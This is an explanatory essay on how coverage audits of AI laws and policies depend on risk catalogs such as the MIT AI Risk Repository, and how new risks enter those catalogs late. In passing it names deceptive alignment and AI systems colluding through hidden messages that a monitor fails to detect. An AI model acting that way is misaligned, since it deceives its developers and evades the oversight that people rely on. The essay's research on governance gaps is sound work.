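# How coverage audits depend on existing catalogs of AI risks and miss new ones

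## What does a coverage audit compare with what?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do harm in many ways, from unfair decisions about job applicants to assistance with building weapons. Researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of lists of such risks. A coverage audit compares one of these lists with a set of documents, such as laws, technical standards or company policies, to find which of the listed risks the documents address. Some writers call this a gap analysis, because the auditor usually wants to find the risks that lawmakers or companies have not addressed.

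A coverage audit compares a set of documents with a risk catalog, which is a published list of AI risks, usually sorted into categories. A person or a language model reads each document and scores it on each category. The auditor puts the scores in a table and looks for gaps, meaning categories that few or none of the documents address.

Suppose a legislature passes a law requiring hospitals to test their diagnostic software against hacking. The scorer gives the law a high mark for security, perhaps a low one for reliability, and zero for environmental harm. After a hundred laws, the auditor adds up the marks in each category. If only two laws earned any mark for environmental harm, the auditor reports a gap. Because the auditor must choose how few laws count as a gap, many audits rank the categories from best to worst covered.

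### The catalog

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers, most of them at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a catalog of AI risks from existing ones. They started from the problem that writers on AI use one word for different risks and different words for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal data from its training text or to people's freedom from government surveillance. The researchers gathered 74 existing frameworks (documents that propose their own classification of AI risks) and extracted 1,725 risks from them. All but five of the frameworks date from after 2020. The public database links each risk to the paper it came from, with quotations and page numbers, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* page.

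The researchers sorted the entries in two ways. Their Causal Taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether this is done on purpose, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. Their Domain Taxonomy classifies risks by the kind of harm, in seven domains split into 24 subdomains. Audits of governance documents use the Domain Taxonomy, and the scorer marks its 24 subdomains as categories.

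The difference between entries and categories matters for reading any result. Nobody scores a law against 1,725 entries. The scorer works with 24 short definitions, into which Slattery and colleagues could fit 1,506 of the entries, or 87%. The remaining entries gave too little detail or did not describe a risk at all; one framework, for instance, had simply listed "Governance - Regulation". Three of the definitions, in paraphrase, give an idea of their grain:

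- AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks: weaknesses in AI systems, in the software tools for building them or in hardware, which someone can exploit to break in, take data or make the system behave unsafely.
- Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits: AI concentrates power and resources in the hands of certain groups, above all those who own or can use powerful systems, and inequality grows.
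- Governance failure: regulation and oversight do not keep pace with the development of AI, so that nobody manages its risks properly.

These categories are broad and overlap. A rule against AI-written malware could count under both "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", since both definitions include offensive hacking. Slattery and colleagues say that the domains are not mutually exclusive, and that they have not formally tested whether outsiders would sort a new risk into the same category as they did. Two careful scorers may therefore score a borderline rule differently.

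The Repository's merged catalog gives an auditor broader coverage than any single framework. It has 24 subdomains, of which the average framework covers 8, the narrowest 1 and the broadest 20. However, the Repository does not estimate how likely or severe its risks are, so an empty row in an audit may represent a catastrophic risk or a minor one.

### The documents and the scorer

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the Repository, has used the 24 subdomains for a large audit with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The *MIT AI Governance Map* presents the initiative's results in seven interactive dashboards, one of which lets readers look up the marks of a single document.

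The documents come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory updates regularly. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues pointed to a lack of shared descriptive concepts in a field where laws, standards and norms were multiplying. AGORA includes a law, regulation, standard or comparable text only if it deals directly and substantively with building, releasing or using AI systems. A general competition statute or a limit on power-station emissions may bind AI companies without mentioning AI, and will normally fall outside the archive. A low count under power centralization or environmental harm is therefore evidence only about AI-specific rules.

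Mylius, Slattery and colleagues published the pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, in October 2025. Scoring more than 950 documents against 24 categories takes about 23,000 scores, a heavy load for human readers, so the team used a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to read and write prose. According to CSET, the researchers compared five LLMs with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score the whole set. In the same run, the model sorted the documents by the industries and kinds of actor they concern.

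Six documents are a small sample for choosing a model to judge 950. With 24 categories, they yield 144 document-category pairs, and many of those were probably easy to score as zero because most laws touch on only some of the risks. The comparison could show which of the five models came closest to the human reviewers on these documents, but it could hardly establish how often that model errs on a category such as AI welfare, which may not have come up in them at all.

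CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update in April 2026 that covers more than 1,000 documents and also classifies them by legislative status, the stage of an AI system's life they regulate, and the type of system they name. According to a summary of the update report in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven (2026), also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the pilot scored coverage on a five-point scale, and the update uses three points: no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage. The team considered the shorter scale more reliable, and it rewrote the instructions to the model to reduce overconfident scoring. Scorers agree more easily on a coarse scale, but it hides differences among documents with the same score.

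### The gaps

CSET's account of the pilot lists the top three and bottom three categories in the ranking, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the top five and bottom five for the current map.

| | Pilot, October 2025 (over 950 documents) | Update, April 2026 (over 1,000 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Most covered | Governance failure; security vulnerabilities and attacks; lack of transparency or interpretability | Security vulnerabilities and attacks; governance failure; weak capability or robustness; compromised privacy; lack of transparency |
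| Least covered | AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks; economic and cultural devaluation; power centralization; environmental harm |

Before the recent advances in AI, regulators already had concepts and legal tools for most of the categories at the top, such as privacy and security, which have long had their own bodies of law. The Initiative gives this as one possible reason for the pattern, along with how mature each topic is in policy debate. Among the categories at the bottom, "AI welfare and rights" covers the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, and "multi-agent risks" covers what happens when many AI systems interact, for example by colluding.

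The three least-covered categories in the pilot ranked lowest again in the update, although the team had changed both the scale and the instructions. Their low rank evidently does not depend on either. But both rounds used documents from the same archive, so the agreement is no reason to expect the same ranking in documents from elsewhere.

The Initiative warns against reading the results as a picture of world governance. Most of the documents are English-language texts from US government bodies, the majority of them federal, and many are proposals. According to Learnbydoingwithsteven's summary, the classifiers labelled the vast majority of documents as hard law, meaning legally binding text, but only 44% of those are in force, while 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals. A bill that died in committee can therefore receive the same score for privacy as a statute that courts enforce.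 Readers who want to know which risks the law now addresses, rather than which ones legislators have considered, can filter the dashboards for enacted documents.

The Initiative also warns that its scoring model tends to find coverage wherever a document uses the vocabulary of governance. For example, learnbydoingwithsteven reports that the model counts broad phrases such as "risk management" as coverage of governance failure. This is probably part of the reason governance failure was among the most-covered categories in both rounds. A bill that orders an agency to write a risk management plan contains the phrase, but it may not address the danger that regulation falls behind the technology. Low scores are more reliable, because if a model that errs towards finding coverage still finds little in a category, there is probably little to find in these documents. The size of the error is unknown,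 because the Initiative has not yet finished its systematic validation study and relies on spot checks in the meantime.

Both sides of the comparison also date from a particular time. In late November 2026, the map still used a snapshot of AGORA from 23 March 2026, so its counts leave out laws that took effect after March. The catalog was older. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced Version 4, which has 74 frameworks, on 4 December 2025, and the initiative's index of its own resources listed no later version in August 2026.

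### What an audit is good for

A single person can run a coverage audit. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 governance instruments against 29 risk subcategories, giving 609 scores. The instruments include the European Union's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, Anthropic's own safety policy and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Franklin gave 0 where an instrument does not address the risk, 1 where it refers to the risk, 2 where it contains some provisions for reducing it, and 3 where it adds a way to enforce them. The average score was 0.64, which is below the score for only referring to a risk.

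Franklin counted what an instrument mandates and ignored what it implies, so aspirational language in a preamble could earn at most a 1. This approach tends to undercount coverage, while MIT's model tends to overcount it. Yet Franklin found economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed, and the MIT map places the devaluation of human effort and the concentration of power near the bottom. Because Franklin used a different catalog, set of documents and scorer, this partial agreement is better evidence of a real gap than the agreement between MIT's two rounds. The numbers are not comparable, because "coverage" means something close to obligation in Franklin's audit and can mean little more than discussion in MIT's.

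These audits are also easy to repeat. Once a team has a catalog, an archive and instructions for a model, it can score new documents, and about six months after the pilot the MIT team scored a larger set with three further classifications. To follow a category over time, though, an auditor has to keep the same scale. The MIT team's scale changed from five points to three between October 2025 and April 2026, so a reader can compare the ranks from those dates but not the scores.

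A coverage audit helps people notice when known risks are being neglected. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, described the Repository as a checklist for finding shortcomings in how organisations respond, such as everyone working on one risk while overlooking others of similar importance. Slattery and colleagues likewise suggest that companies document how they deal with each relevant subdomain.

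The Repository contains no estimates of severity, so an auditor needs another source to judge which gaps matter most. *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026) announces a later survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed the same 24 categories. The experts judged that, on current trends, 18 of the 24 were each more than 10% likely to lead to a catastrophe, defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. These figures are judgements, and the researchers advise against adding them up because the categories overlap, but an auditor can still use them to rank the gaps by severity. For example, power centralization is among the five categories from which the experts expected the most severe harm, and among the five that the fewest documents in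 the MIT map address.

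## Why can an audit not report a risk that its catalog lacks?

The experts who judged the severity of AI risks used the same 24 categories as the MIT audit, so their survey has no estimates for risks outside them. The audit has the same limit because of how auditors calculate coverage.

### Rows, columns and gaps

An auditor's table has one row for each document and one column for each category. The coverage of a category is the share of documents whose mark in its column reaches some minimum. Write D for the set of documents, C for the set of categories, and s(d, c) for the mark of document d on category c. Then

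coverage(c) = (number of documents d in D with s(d, c) ≥ minimum mark) ÷ (number of documents in D)

and the gaps are all the categories c in C whose coverage falls below a threshold that the auditor sets.

Here c stands only for members of C, so every gap the auditor can report is one of the auditor's own categories, whatever the documents contain. Doubling the number of documents, hiring better readers or moving the threshold may change which columns count as gaps, but none of these adds a column.

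A risk missing from the catalog has no column in the audit's table, so the table looks complete without it. If the scorer skipped a document, by contrast, somebody would probably notice the blank row. Suppose a reader wants to know whether any law deals with AI systems that collude on prices. If the audit doesn't list this among the gaps, the reader may conclude that the auditor found the subject well covered, even though nobody checked.

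Peter Slattery, who leads the Repository project, had a similar worry. In the announcement by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, he said that decision-makers who rely on a single framework might "miss important concerns, and develop collective blind spots". The Repository reduces that danger by merging many frameworks, but an auditor who uses it still works from a list.

Franklin's audit, too, could report its gaps because they were on a list of 29 subcategories before the scoring began. These gaps include crisis coordination and monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Franklin points out that these risks appear regularly in technical safety research.

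### A risk with no category

An older catalog shows how many risks an audit can miss when it relies on a list that has no category for them. Slattery and colleagues began their Domain Taxonomy by trying to fit every risk in their database into the six broad areas of a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. Many did not fit, most commonly those concerning the safety and failures of AI systems, attacks on their security, competition between developers, and failures of governance. The team added categories for these, and by its count the 2022 taxonomy covers only 13 of the present 24 subdomains.

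If an auditor had scored the MIT team's documents against those 13 subdomains alone, the results would have included only one of the five best-covered categories in the April 2026 map, privacy. The auditor would have found three of the five least-covered categories: the devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm. Those gaps would have been real, but the auditor would have missed the two largest, AI welfare and multi-agent risks, and nothing in the results would have shown the omission. Weidinger and colleagues wrote about language models and did not set out to list every AI risk, but a hurried auditor could easily have used their list as a complete one.

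The Repository's admission rules make some omissions likely. The team accepted documents that classify many kinds of risk, and excluded those that cover only one category of risk or one industry, or that are not in English. These rules suit a collection of broad classifications, but a researcher who discovers a new danger will often write a paper about that danger alone, which would normally not qualify. The danger then enters the Repository only when someone includes it in a broader list.

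### A risk inside a broad category

An audit can also miss a risk that has a category, if that category includes other risks. For example, the MIT subdomain "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" covers both AI-assisted hacking and AI-assisted design of biological weapons. Suppose that, of ten documents, eight address only hacking, one addresses only biological weapons, and one addresses neither.

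| Documents | Address A (hacking) | Address B (biological weapons) | Count towards the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Yes | No | Yes |
| One | No | Yes | Yes |
| One | No | No | No |
| Coverage | 80% | 10% | 90% |

The audit shows 90% coverage of the category, although only one of the ten documents discusses biological weapons. That document raises the category's score from 80% to 90%, so weak coverage of biological weapons makes the category look better.

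If a document counts as soon as it addresses any risk in a category, the category's coverage is at least as high as that of its best-covered risk. Adding another risk to the category can raise its score but never lower it. If a category scores 10%, no risk in it has more than 10% coverage, but a high score doesn't guarantee that any particular risk is well covered. For example, the MIT subdomain on dangerous capabilities defines weapons development, cyber-offence and AI development together, so it could score well because of hacking laws alone.

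A graded scale helps a little. On the MIT team's three-point scale, a scorer might give a law that deals only with hacking the middle mark, "minimal coverage". But a law that mentions both risks in passing could get the same mark, so a reader of the table could not tell the two laws apart.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) sorts the risks named in government and company policies into four levels, with four broad categories at the top and 314 narrow ones at the bottom. Harassment, a third-level category, appears in all 13 sets of company policies the researchers examined, so its coverage is 100%. But it contains 11 narrower risks, such as threats, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company names more than six of them. The gap matters little here, since several of the 11 are near-synonyms and a ban on abuse would presumably catch most bullying.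 Still, the researchers warn that policies can agree on broad categories while differing widely on specific risks.

Franklin's averages may hide a gap in the same way. Franklin sorted the subcategories into eight groups, and "Alignment & Control" has the highest average, 1.04 on a scale from 0 to 3. That group presumably includes monitoring for deceptive alignment, which Franklin lists among the risks that existing policy does not clearly cover. Someone who read only the eight averages would think "Alignment & Control" was the best-governed group.

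A broad definition also leaves the scorer more room for error, as the inflated scores for "governance failure" showed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative team wrote in notes to its *AI Governance Map* that it could not treat the category's ranking among the most covered categories as a finding.

### A catalog built from the documents it audits

Missing categories are hardest to notice when the auditor derives the catalog from the audited documents. The AIR 2024 taxonomy is a clear case because its makers explain each step in building it.

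The researchers first collected 24 policies. Eight came from governments: two European Union laws, a US executive order of October 2023 and five Chinese regulations. The other 16 came from nine AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Baidu, and were mostly rules about what customers may not do with a model. The researchers read every line themselves, because language models might have invented risks, and wrote down each risk that a policy explicitly named. They merged overlapping risks and grouped them into broader categories. Finally, they compared the same policies with the finished taxonomy and found, for instance, that DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each cover more than 70% of its 45 third-level categories.

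In this method, a narrow risk gets a category only if at least one of the 24 policies names it, so the lowest possible coverage is 1 in 24, or about 4%. The researchers can find a risk that 23 of the policies omit, but a risk that all 24 omit has no category. The 70% figure is therefore a share of the risks that these governments and companies wrote down between them.

The most striking gap the paper reports is at this lower limit. No company policy covers the disempowerment of workers, which includes heavy surveillance and worse jobs. The category exists only because the US executive order mentions it, and none of the other regulations do. If the order's drafters had left out one sentence about workers, the paper would not have had this category and could not have reported that companies neglect the subject, even though the companies' policies would have been the same.

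The choice of documents also determined which kinds of risk the catalog could include. The researchers wanted risks that companies legally prohibit, because these are the easiest to compare with binding government rules. They therefore excluded the policies in which developers describe the dangerous capabilities they will test for before releasing a model, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. That was sensible for their purpose, but rules for customers cover what customers do, so they are unlikely to include the risk of a system pursuing its own goals.

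The Repository includes this taxonomy, evidently as the entry "Zeng (2024)". Although the taxonomy has 314 categories, Slattery and colleagues matched it to only 11 of the 24 MIT subdomains. They matched it to none of the six under "AI system safety, failures & limitations", where they place misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities and multi-agent risks. The taxonomy has so many categories partly because it pairs each kind of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data, which gives 72 categories, and treats discrimination in the same way, which gives 60 more. These 132 categories make up 42% of the total.

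A risk missing from a catalog will also be missing from whatever people build on that catalog. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) describes a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models, that takes its categories from AIR 2024, a catalog of harms that governments and companies had already named. A good result on the benchmark therefore covers only those harms.

The MIT audit is less exposed to this problem because its catalog and its documents come from different sources. Of the Repository's 74 frameworks, 59 are journal articles, preprints or conference papers and 15 are reports, while AGORA consists of laws, standards and similar texts. The audit could show AI welfare and multi-agent risks as gaps because researchers had written about them and lawmakers mostly had not. The sources are not fully separate, since the 74 frameworks include some from government bodies such as NIST, and researchers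 and officials read one another's work. The audit would not report a risk that both groups had overlooked.

### Multi-agent risks before and after April 2025

The history of one category, harm from interactions between AI systems, lets us compare what an auditor can report with and without a column for it. Slattery and colleagues describe three ways such harm can occur even if each system is safe alone. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate. In one simulation, driving models trained on either US or Indian customs for giving way to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although all were trying to clear a path. Systems with different goals may fight over resources. Systems may also cooperate in ways nobody wants, for example by passing hidden messages that an equally capable monitoring system does not detect.

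The Repository's first version, in 2024, had 43 frameworks, and none of its 23 subdomains was for multi-agent risks. In April 2025, the team added 22 frameworks and a subdomain for multi-agent risks, according to *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Six months later, multi-agent risks were among the three least-covered categories in the pilot audit by the MIT team and CSET.

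If that column were removed from the October 2025 table, the other 23 categories would keep roughly their old scores, though a language model given a shorter list of definitions might mark a few documents differently. AI welfare and the devaluation of human effort would stay in the bottom three, joined by the category that had been fourth from the bottom. The ranking would look as complete as before, but a legislator reading it would learn nothing about multi-agent systems.

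The gap must have existed before April 2025. AGORA keeps laws and bills after they lapse, so the set that the team scored in October still included the texts from before April that the archive had collected. If few documents covered multi-agent risks in October, few can have done so in April. Only the catalog had changed enough to make the gap visible. This is an inference, because the team did not publish an audit of the same documents with the old list.

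It is unclear how serious the gap is, because general competition law, which AGORA mostly leaves out, might cover some collusion between AI systems that set prices. That uncertainty affects how to interpret the low score, but if the catalog had only 23 categories, the audit would have produced no score for this risk.

The new column, for multi-agent risks, came from the research literature. Scoring more laws against the old list would not have produced it. By Slattery and colleagues' classification, none of the first 43 frameworks contains a multi-agent risk, while five of the current 74 do. One of the five, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, is entirely about multi-agent systems. It entered the Repository despite the rule against documents on a single category of risk, so a stricter reading of the rule might have delayed the new column.

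We know about this case because the catalog added multi-agent risks in April 2025. The case doesn't show how many risks the catalog still lacks.

### Objections

A catalog with a category called "any other harm from AI" has a column for every risk, but such a broad category can hide gaps in the coverage of particular risks. Under the rule about bundled risks, adding a risk to a category can raise that category's coverage but never lower it. In the extreme case, the catalog has a single column, "AI risk", and nearly every document in AGORA counts as covering it, because the archive admits only texts that deal directly with AI. Coverage is then close to 100%, and the auditor finds no gaps and learns nothing about any particular danger.

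Slattery and colleagues revised the MIT subdomains, now 24, until every relevant risk in their database had a place. They built the first version the same way, yet 22 more frameworks led them to add a subdomain for multi-agent risks. A catalog built this way is complete only relative to the literature its makers have read. They could instead have put multi-agent risks under an existing subdomain, such as "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that perform unreliably under varying conditions. Every law that requires reliability tests would then have counted towards the subdomain containing multi-agent risks. Since that subdomain is among the five best covered in the April 2026 map, its high score would have hidden the neglect of multi-agent risks.

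Narrower categories hide less, and AIR 2024 recommends them, noting that many AI risk taxonomies have fewer than 50 categories. But they make an audit more work. Scoring 950 documents against 314 categories takes about 298,000 marks, 13 times as many as the pilot audit needed. Narrower categories also don't help with a risk outside the catalog's scope. For example, none of AIR 2024's 314 categories covers AI system safety.

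An audit cannot report a risk missing from its catalog, even if most harm comes from familiar risks such as fraud, discrimination and breaches of privacy, which nearly every broad catalog lists. If most harm does come from these risks, an audit that misses a few new ones still directs attention to most of what matters. That is a good reason to run audits, and it may be enough for an official with money for only one new programme. But the Repository and the expert survey cannot confirm that familiar risks cause most harm, because neither compares the 24 listed categories with anything outside the list. Estimating the share of harm from unlisted risks would require evidence that does not start from the list, such as records of actual accidents and crimes.

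Another problem with the objection is that known risks are not always listed. Specialists were already writing about multi-agent risks when the Repository had no category for them. Most of the dangers an auditor misses may be ones that specialists know well but catalog makers have not yet included. These dangers may also take little effort to address. A first rule on a neglected danger could easily prevent more harm than a tenth rule on privacy, even if privacy breaches do more damage overall.

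Every search for risks starts from some idea of what counts as harm, but that idea need not fix in advance what the search can find. People who scan for future problems, or who attack an AI system to see what it will do, start with such ideas too, so it may seem unfair to hold this against audits alone. Slattery and colleagues concede that their starting framework acts as a "lens" and may distort the sources they fitted into it. They still ended with categories that the framework did not contain, because they kept the risks that did not fit and asked what those had in common.

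A scorer in a coverage audit normally has nowhere to record a harm that fits none of the catalog's categories. An auditor could ask the scorer to note such harms, which would add any risk that at least one document mentions. The audit would still miss risks that none of the documents mention. AIR 2024 has the same limit with the 24 policies it draws on.

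## How long does a new risk take to enter a catalog?

Catalog lag is the time between the first public description of a risk and its appearance as a category in a catalog. When the lag is long, auditors learn late which risks lawmakers have neglected.

Collusion through hidden messages, one of the multi-agent risks in the MIT catalog, took more than a year to enter it. Slattery and colleagues cite a preprint devoted to this risk, which Motwani and colleagues posted in February 2024. A year later, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) included collusion in a broader account of how interacting AI systems can fail. Its lead author, Lewis Hammond, had also worked on the preprint.

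| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Researchers publish a paper on this risk alone | February 2024 |
| Researchers include the risk in a broader report | February 2025 |
| The MIT editors add the report and create a multi-agent category | April 2025 |
| The MIT team and CSET score laws on the new category | October 2025 |

The new category came 14 months after the preprint by Motwani and colleagues. Twelve of those months passed before the broader report came out, and only two between the report and the category. The audit came 20 months after the preprint. Someone may have described the danger earlier, so the category took at least 14 months to appear.

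A risk that first appears as an accident or a crime takes longer to enter a catalog, because researchers have to collect reports before they can classify them. Two frameworks in the Repository were built from such reports. Li and colleagues sorted 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, sorted 135 involving chatbots. The MIT editors added both frameworks in December 2025.

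### How the editors find frameworks

The MIT team searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers on 4 April 2024. The search returned only documents whose title, abstract or keywords mentioned AI and included both a word for a classification or overview (such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review") and a word for danger ("risk", "harm" or "hazard"). A paper announcing one new attack on a model may contain no word for a classification or overview, and the search would then miss it.

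The searches and early consultations with experts produced 17,288 unique records. Two reviewers screened them with ASReview, a program that learns from each decision to accept or reject a record and moves the most promising ones to the top. They screened 7,945 records, and their stopping rules left the other 9,343 unscreened. The reviewers had named four key papers that the program should find. It found three, but ranked the fourth several thousand records further down. They switched to another model, which put the missing paper among its first two suggestions.

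The team read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. It found 21 of these through the database search, 13 by following citations and nine through experts, so a database search alone would have missed about half.

The rule against papers on a single category of risk, which the team adopted after registering its research plan, adds to the delay. The team also excluded papers on very specific tools, such as the image generator DALL-E, so a hazard announced in a paper about one product can enter the catalog only after a broader framework includes it. The team left out commentaries, editorials, theses and book chapters as well, because its pilot searches suggested that these would add many records to screen but few relevant ones.

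Since the original search, the team has relied on recommendations from experts, authors of earlier frameworks and members of the public, who can fill in a form on the project's website. A framework that came out after 4 April 2024 therefore enters the Repository only if someone recommends it. The team accepted 22 of the 44 recommendations it received between May 2024 and March 2025 (50%), and nine of the 78 it received between March and December 2025 (12%).

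Slattery and colleagues do not explain the fall. People may already have recommended the obvious candidates, or the Repository's growing reputation may have attracted more unsuitable ones. The rate is weak evidence of how many new risks the editors turned away, because they screen documents for type and scope, not for whether they contain an unlisted risk. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), the project's spreadsheet lists every document that the editors accepted or excluded, so outsiders can look through the rejected ones.

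### Fitting new risks into an older frame

Once a framework passes screening, an editor copies each of its risks into the database, keeping the original wording as far as possible, and assigns it to a subdomain. The team built the subdomains with a method called "best-fit" framework synthesis. A researcher picks a published classification that roughly suits the material, sorts the items into it, and looks for common themes among those that don't fit. The researcher then adds, splits or renames categories and sorts again until every relevant item has a place. This is quicker than building categories from scratch, which would have meant comparing hundreds of risks with one another.

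Slattery and colleagues chose the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues as their starting framework partly because it covers a wide range of categories and partly because it and its sister papers were among the most cited in the collection. Citations accumulate over years, so choosing by citations favours older frameworks, which are the least likely to include recent risks.

The team then revised the frame in three rounds, in which one researcher sorted 100 risks, then another 100, then the remaining 577. After the first round, the list had 24 subdomains, including one for lethal autonomous weapons. After the second, it had 22, and autonomous weapons no longer had their own subdomain. They now fall under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". In the third round, the team split "AI pursuing its own goals" in two to separate how a system behaves from what it can do, which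 brought the first public version to 23 subdomains.

Under this method, the database gains a new category only when a coder decides that a risk does not fit the existing ones. If a risk fits several, the coder files it under the most relevant one. Since the second version, one person has both extracted and coded the risks in each update, passing unclear cases to the rest of the team. If that person finds a plausible existing category for a new risk, the risk enters the database without getting a category of its own.

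### Four versions in 16 months

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has released four versions of the Repository. This table uses the Initiative's own rounded figures for the number of risks added.

| Version | Released | Frameworks added | Total frameworks | Risks added | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 43 | About 770 | 23 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 56 | About 300 | 23 |
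| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 65 | About 600 | 24 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 74 | About 200 | 24 |

The 22 new frameworks that Burges Salmon counted in April 2025 include the 13 from the previous December. The rounded figures for risks add up to 1,870, but the database has only 1,725 entries. Burges Salmon put the version 3 total at 1,612, so version 4 seems to have added about 113, fewer than the Initiative announced.

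In December 2024, the MIT AI Risk Initiative said it planned to publish an update every quarter in 2025. It published two, in April and December. Slattery and colleagues now describe two review cycles a year. In August 2026, eight months after version 4, the initiative still listed no newer version.

New frameworks wait longer to enter a catalog when it releases new versions less often. If frameworks arrive evenly, the average wait is two months when versions are four months apart and four months when they are eight months apart. An audit then adds to the delay. CSET announced the latest one four months after version 4.

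### The nine frameworks of December 2025

The latest version gives a rough measure of the delay between a framework's publication and its inclusion. Six of its nine frameworks first appeared as preprints, so their month of publication is known. For the other three, the table gives a range or a minimum. The UK government wrote its paper for the AI Safety Summit of 1–2 November 2023, so the delay for that paper was at least 25 months.

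| Framework | First published | Months until December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from robots and other embodied AI | September 2025 | 3 |
| Pathways to catastrophic risks | August 2025 | 4 |
| 499 incidents involving generative AI | May 2025 | 7 |
| Risk management framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | 2025 | 0–11 |
| Survey of responsible language models | January 2025 | 11 |
| MITRE's 135 chatbot incidents | 2024 | 12–23 |
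| Research agenda on the safety of language models | April 2024 | 20 |
| Risks from AI agents that do scientific research | February 2024 | 22 |
| UK government paper on frontier AI | 2023 | At least 25 |

The median wait is 11 months, which is the wait for the language-model survey. Of the other frameworks, four had waits of 11 months or less and four had waits of at least 12. Three of the dates are known only to the year, but the median is the same wherever in those years they fall. The MIT AI Risk Initiative dates the survey to 2024, but the survey's preprint appeared in January 2025.

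The longest delays are partly due to the Repository's age, since four of the nine frameworks came out, or may have come out, before its first version. If we count no time before the Repository's launch in August 2024, no delay exceeds 16 months, and the median is still 11. The true median is probably longer, because the table includes only frameworks that the editors had found by December 2025. It leaves out any framework from early 2025 that nobody had yet recommended to them, though its delay was already months long.

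The same calculation for version 3 gives a shorter median wait of six months, with a range of two to 18, based on the seven of its nine frameworks that have a known month of publication. With so few frameworks, one or two late recommendations can move the median by months, so the increase from six to 11 months is weak evidence of a trend.

The UK paper shows how much inclusion in the Repository depends on recommendations. It was written for a summit of governments, yet the MIT editors missed it in their first three versions. They had added another UK government paper from 2023, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, in December 2024, a year before they added this one.

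A framework's delay matters only if it contains something that the catalog lacks. The catalog needs only one framework to introduce a risk, so

lag of a risk ≥ (date when the editors add the first framework that contains it) − (date of its first public description)

The lag can be longer than this if the editors put the risk into an existing category. Slattery and colleagues matched the UK paper to eight subdomains, including discrimination, disinformation and loss of human agency. All eight were already in the first version, so the paper's long delay did not cause auditors to miss any categories.

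The delay in adding the language-model research agenda probably did make the Repository slower to cover multi-agent risks. Anwar and colleagues posted the agenda in April 2024, and its challenges include the safety failures of multi-agent systems. If the editors had added it to the first version, the Repository would have contained a multi-agent risk in August 2024, eight months before the new subdomain appeared. They might still have filed that risk under an existing subdomain, but they would have had to decide where it belonged. Instead, the agenda entered the Repository in December 2025, eight months after the subdomain.

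### How often other catalogs change

Other teams also revise their catalogs at intervals of many months. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Weidinger, published versions of their taxonomy in December 2021, in 2022 and in October 2023. Slattery and colleagues coded the first two as covering 13 of the 24 MIT subdomains and the third as covering 15. One of the two additions concerns AI systems that pursue their own goals. Everitt and colleagues had reviewed the existing research on this danger in May 2018, more than five years earlier. Part of the difference between the versions arises because the first two dealt only with language models.

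MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published version 0.5 of its safety benchmark in April 2024 and version 1.0 eight months later, in December. The MIT team found overreliance on AI only in version 1.0 and unreliable performance only in version 0.5. An audit that used the newer list would therefore gain a column for overreliance and lose the one for unreliable performance.

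Changes to some catalogs are hard to trace. IBM publishes its AI Risk Atlas as a web page, and the MIT team lists it under 2025 without a version number. IBM can edit the page at any time, so an auditor who uses it should keep a dated copy so that others can check later which categories it listed.

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the risks from general-purpose AI, now comes out more often. An interim version appeared in 2024, the first full report in January 2025, and the first "key update" on 15 October 2025. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) followed in November and covered methods of managing risk. According to the University of Maryland's *New International AI Safety Update Warns of Rapidly Evolving Risks*, the October update covered new training techniques that let AI systems solve complex problems in mathematics, coding and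 science. The experts concluded that recent advances were increasing cybersecurity and biosecurity risks. In an opinion piece about the update, mentioned in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, they also stressed how fast the field was advancing.

The experts saw reason to revise their account of AI's abilities and risks after nine months, while the median framework in the last MIT update took 11 months to enter the catalog. However, the catalog already covered the risks in the October update. The MIT subdomain on cyberattacks and weapons dates from the first version, so an auditor could score laws on it. These risks had become more serious, but the Repository has no severity estimates for its editors to raise. A faster schedule would have helped auditors only with risks that had no category yet, such as some of those from AI agents.

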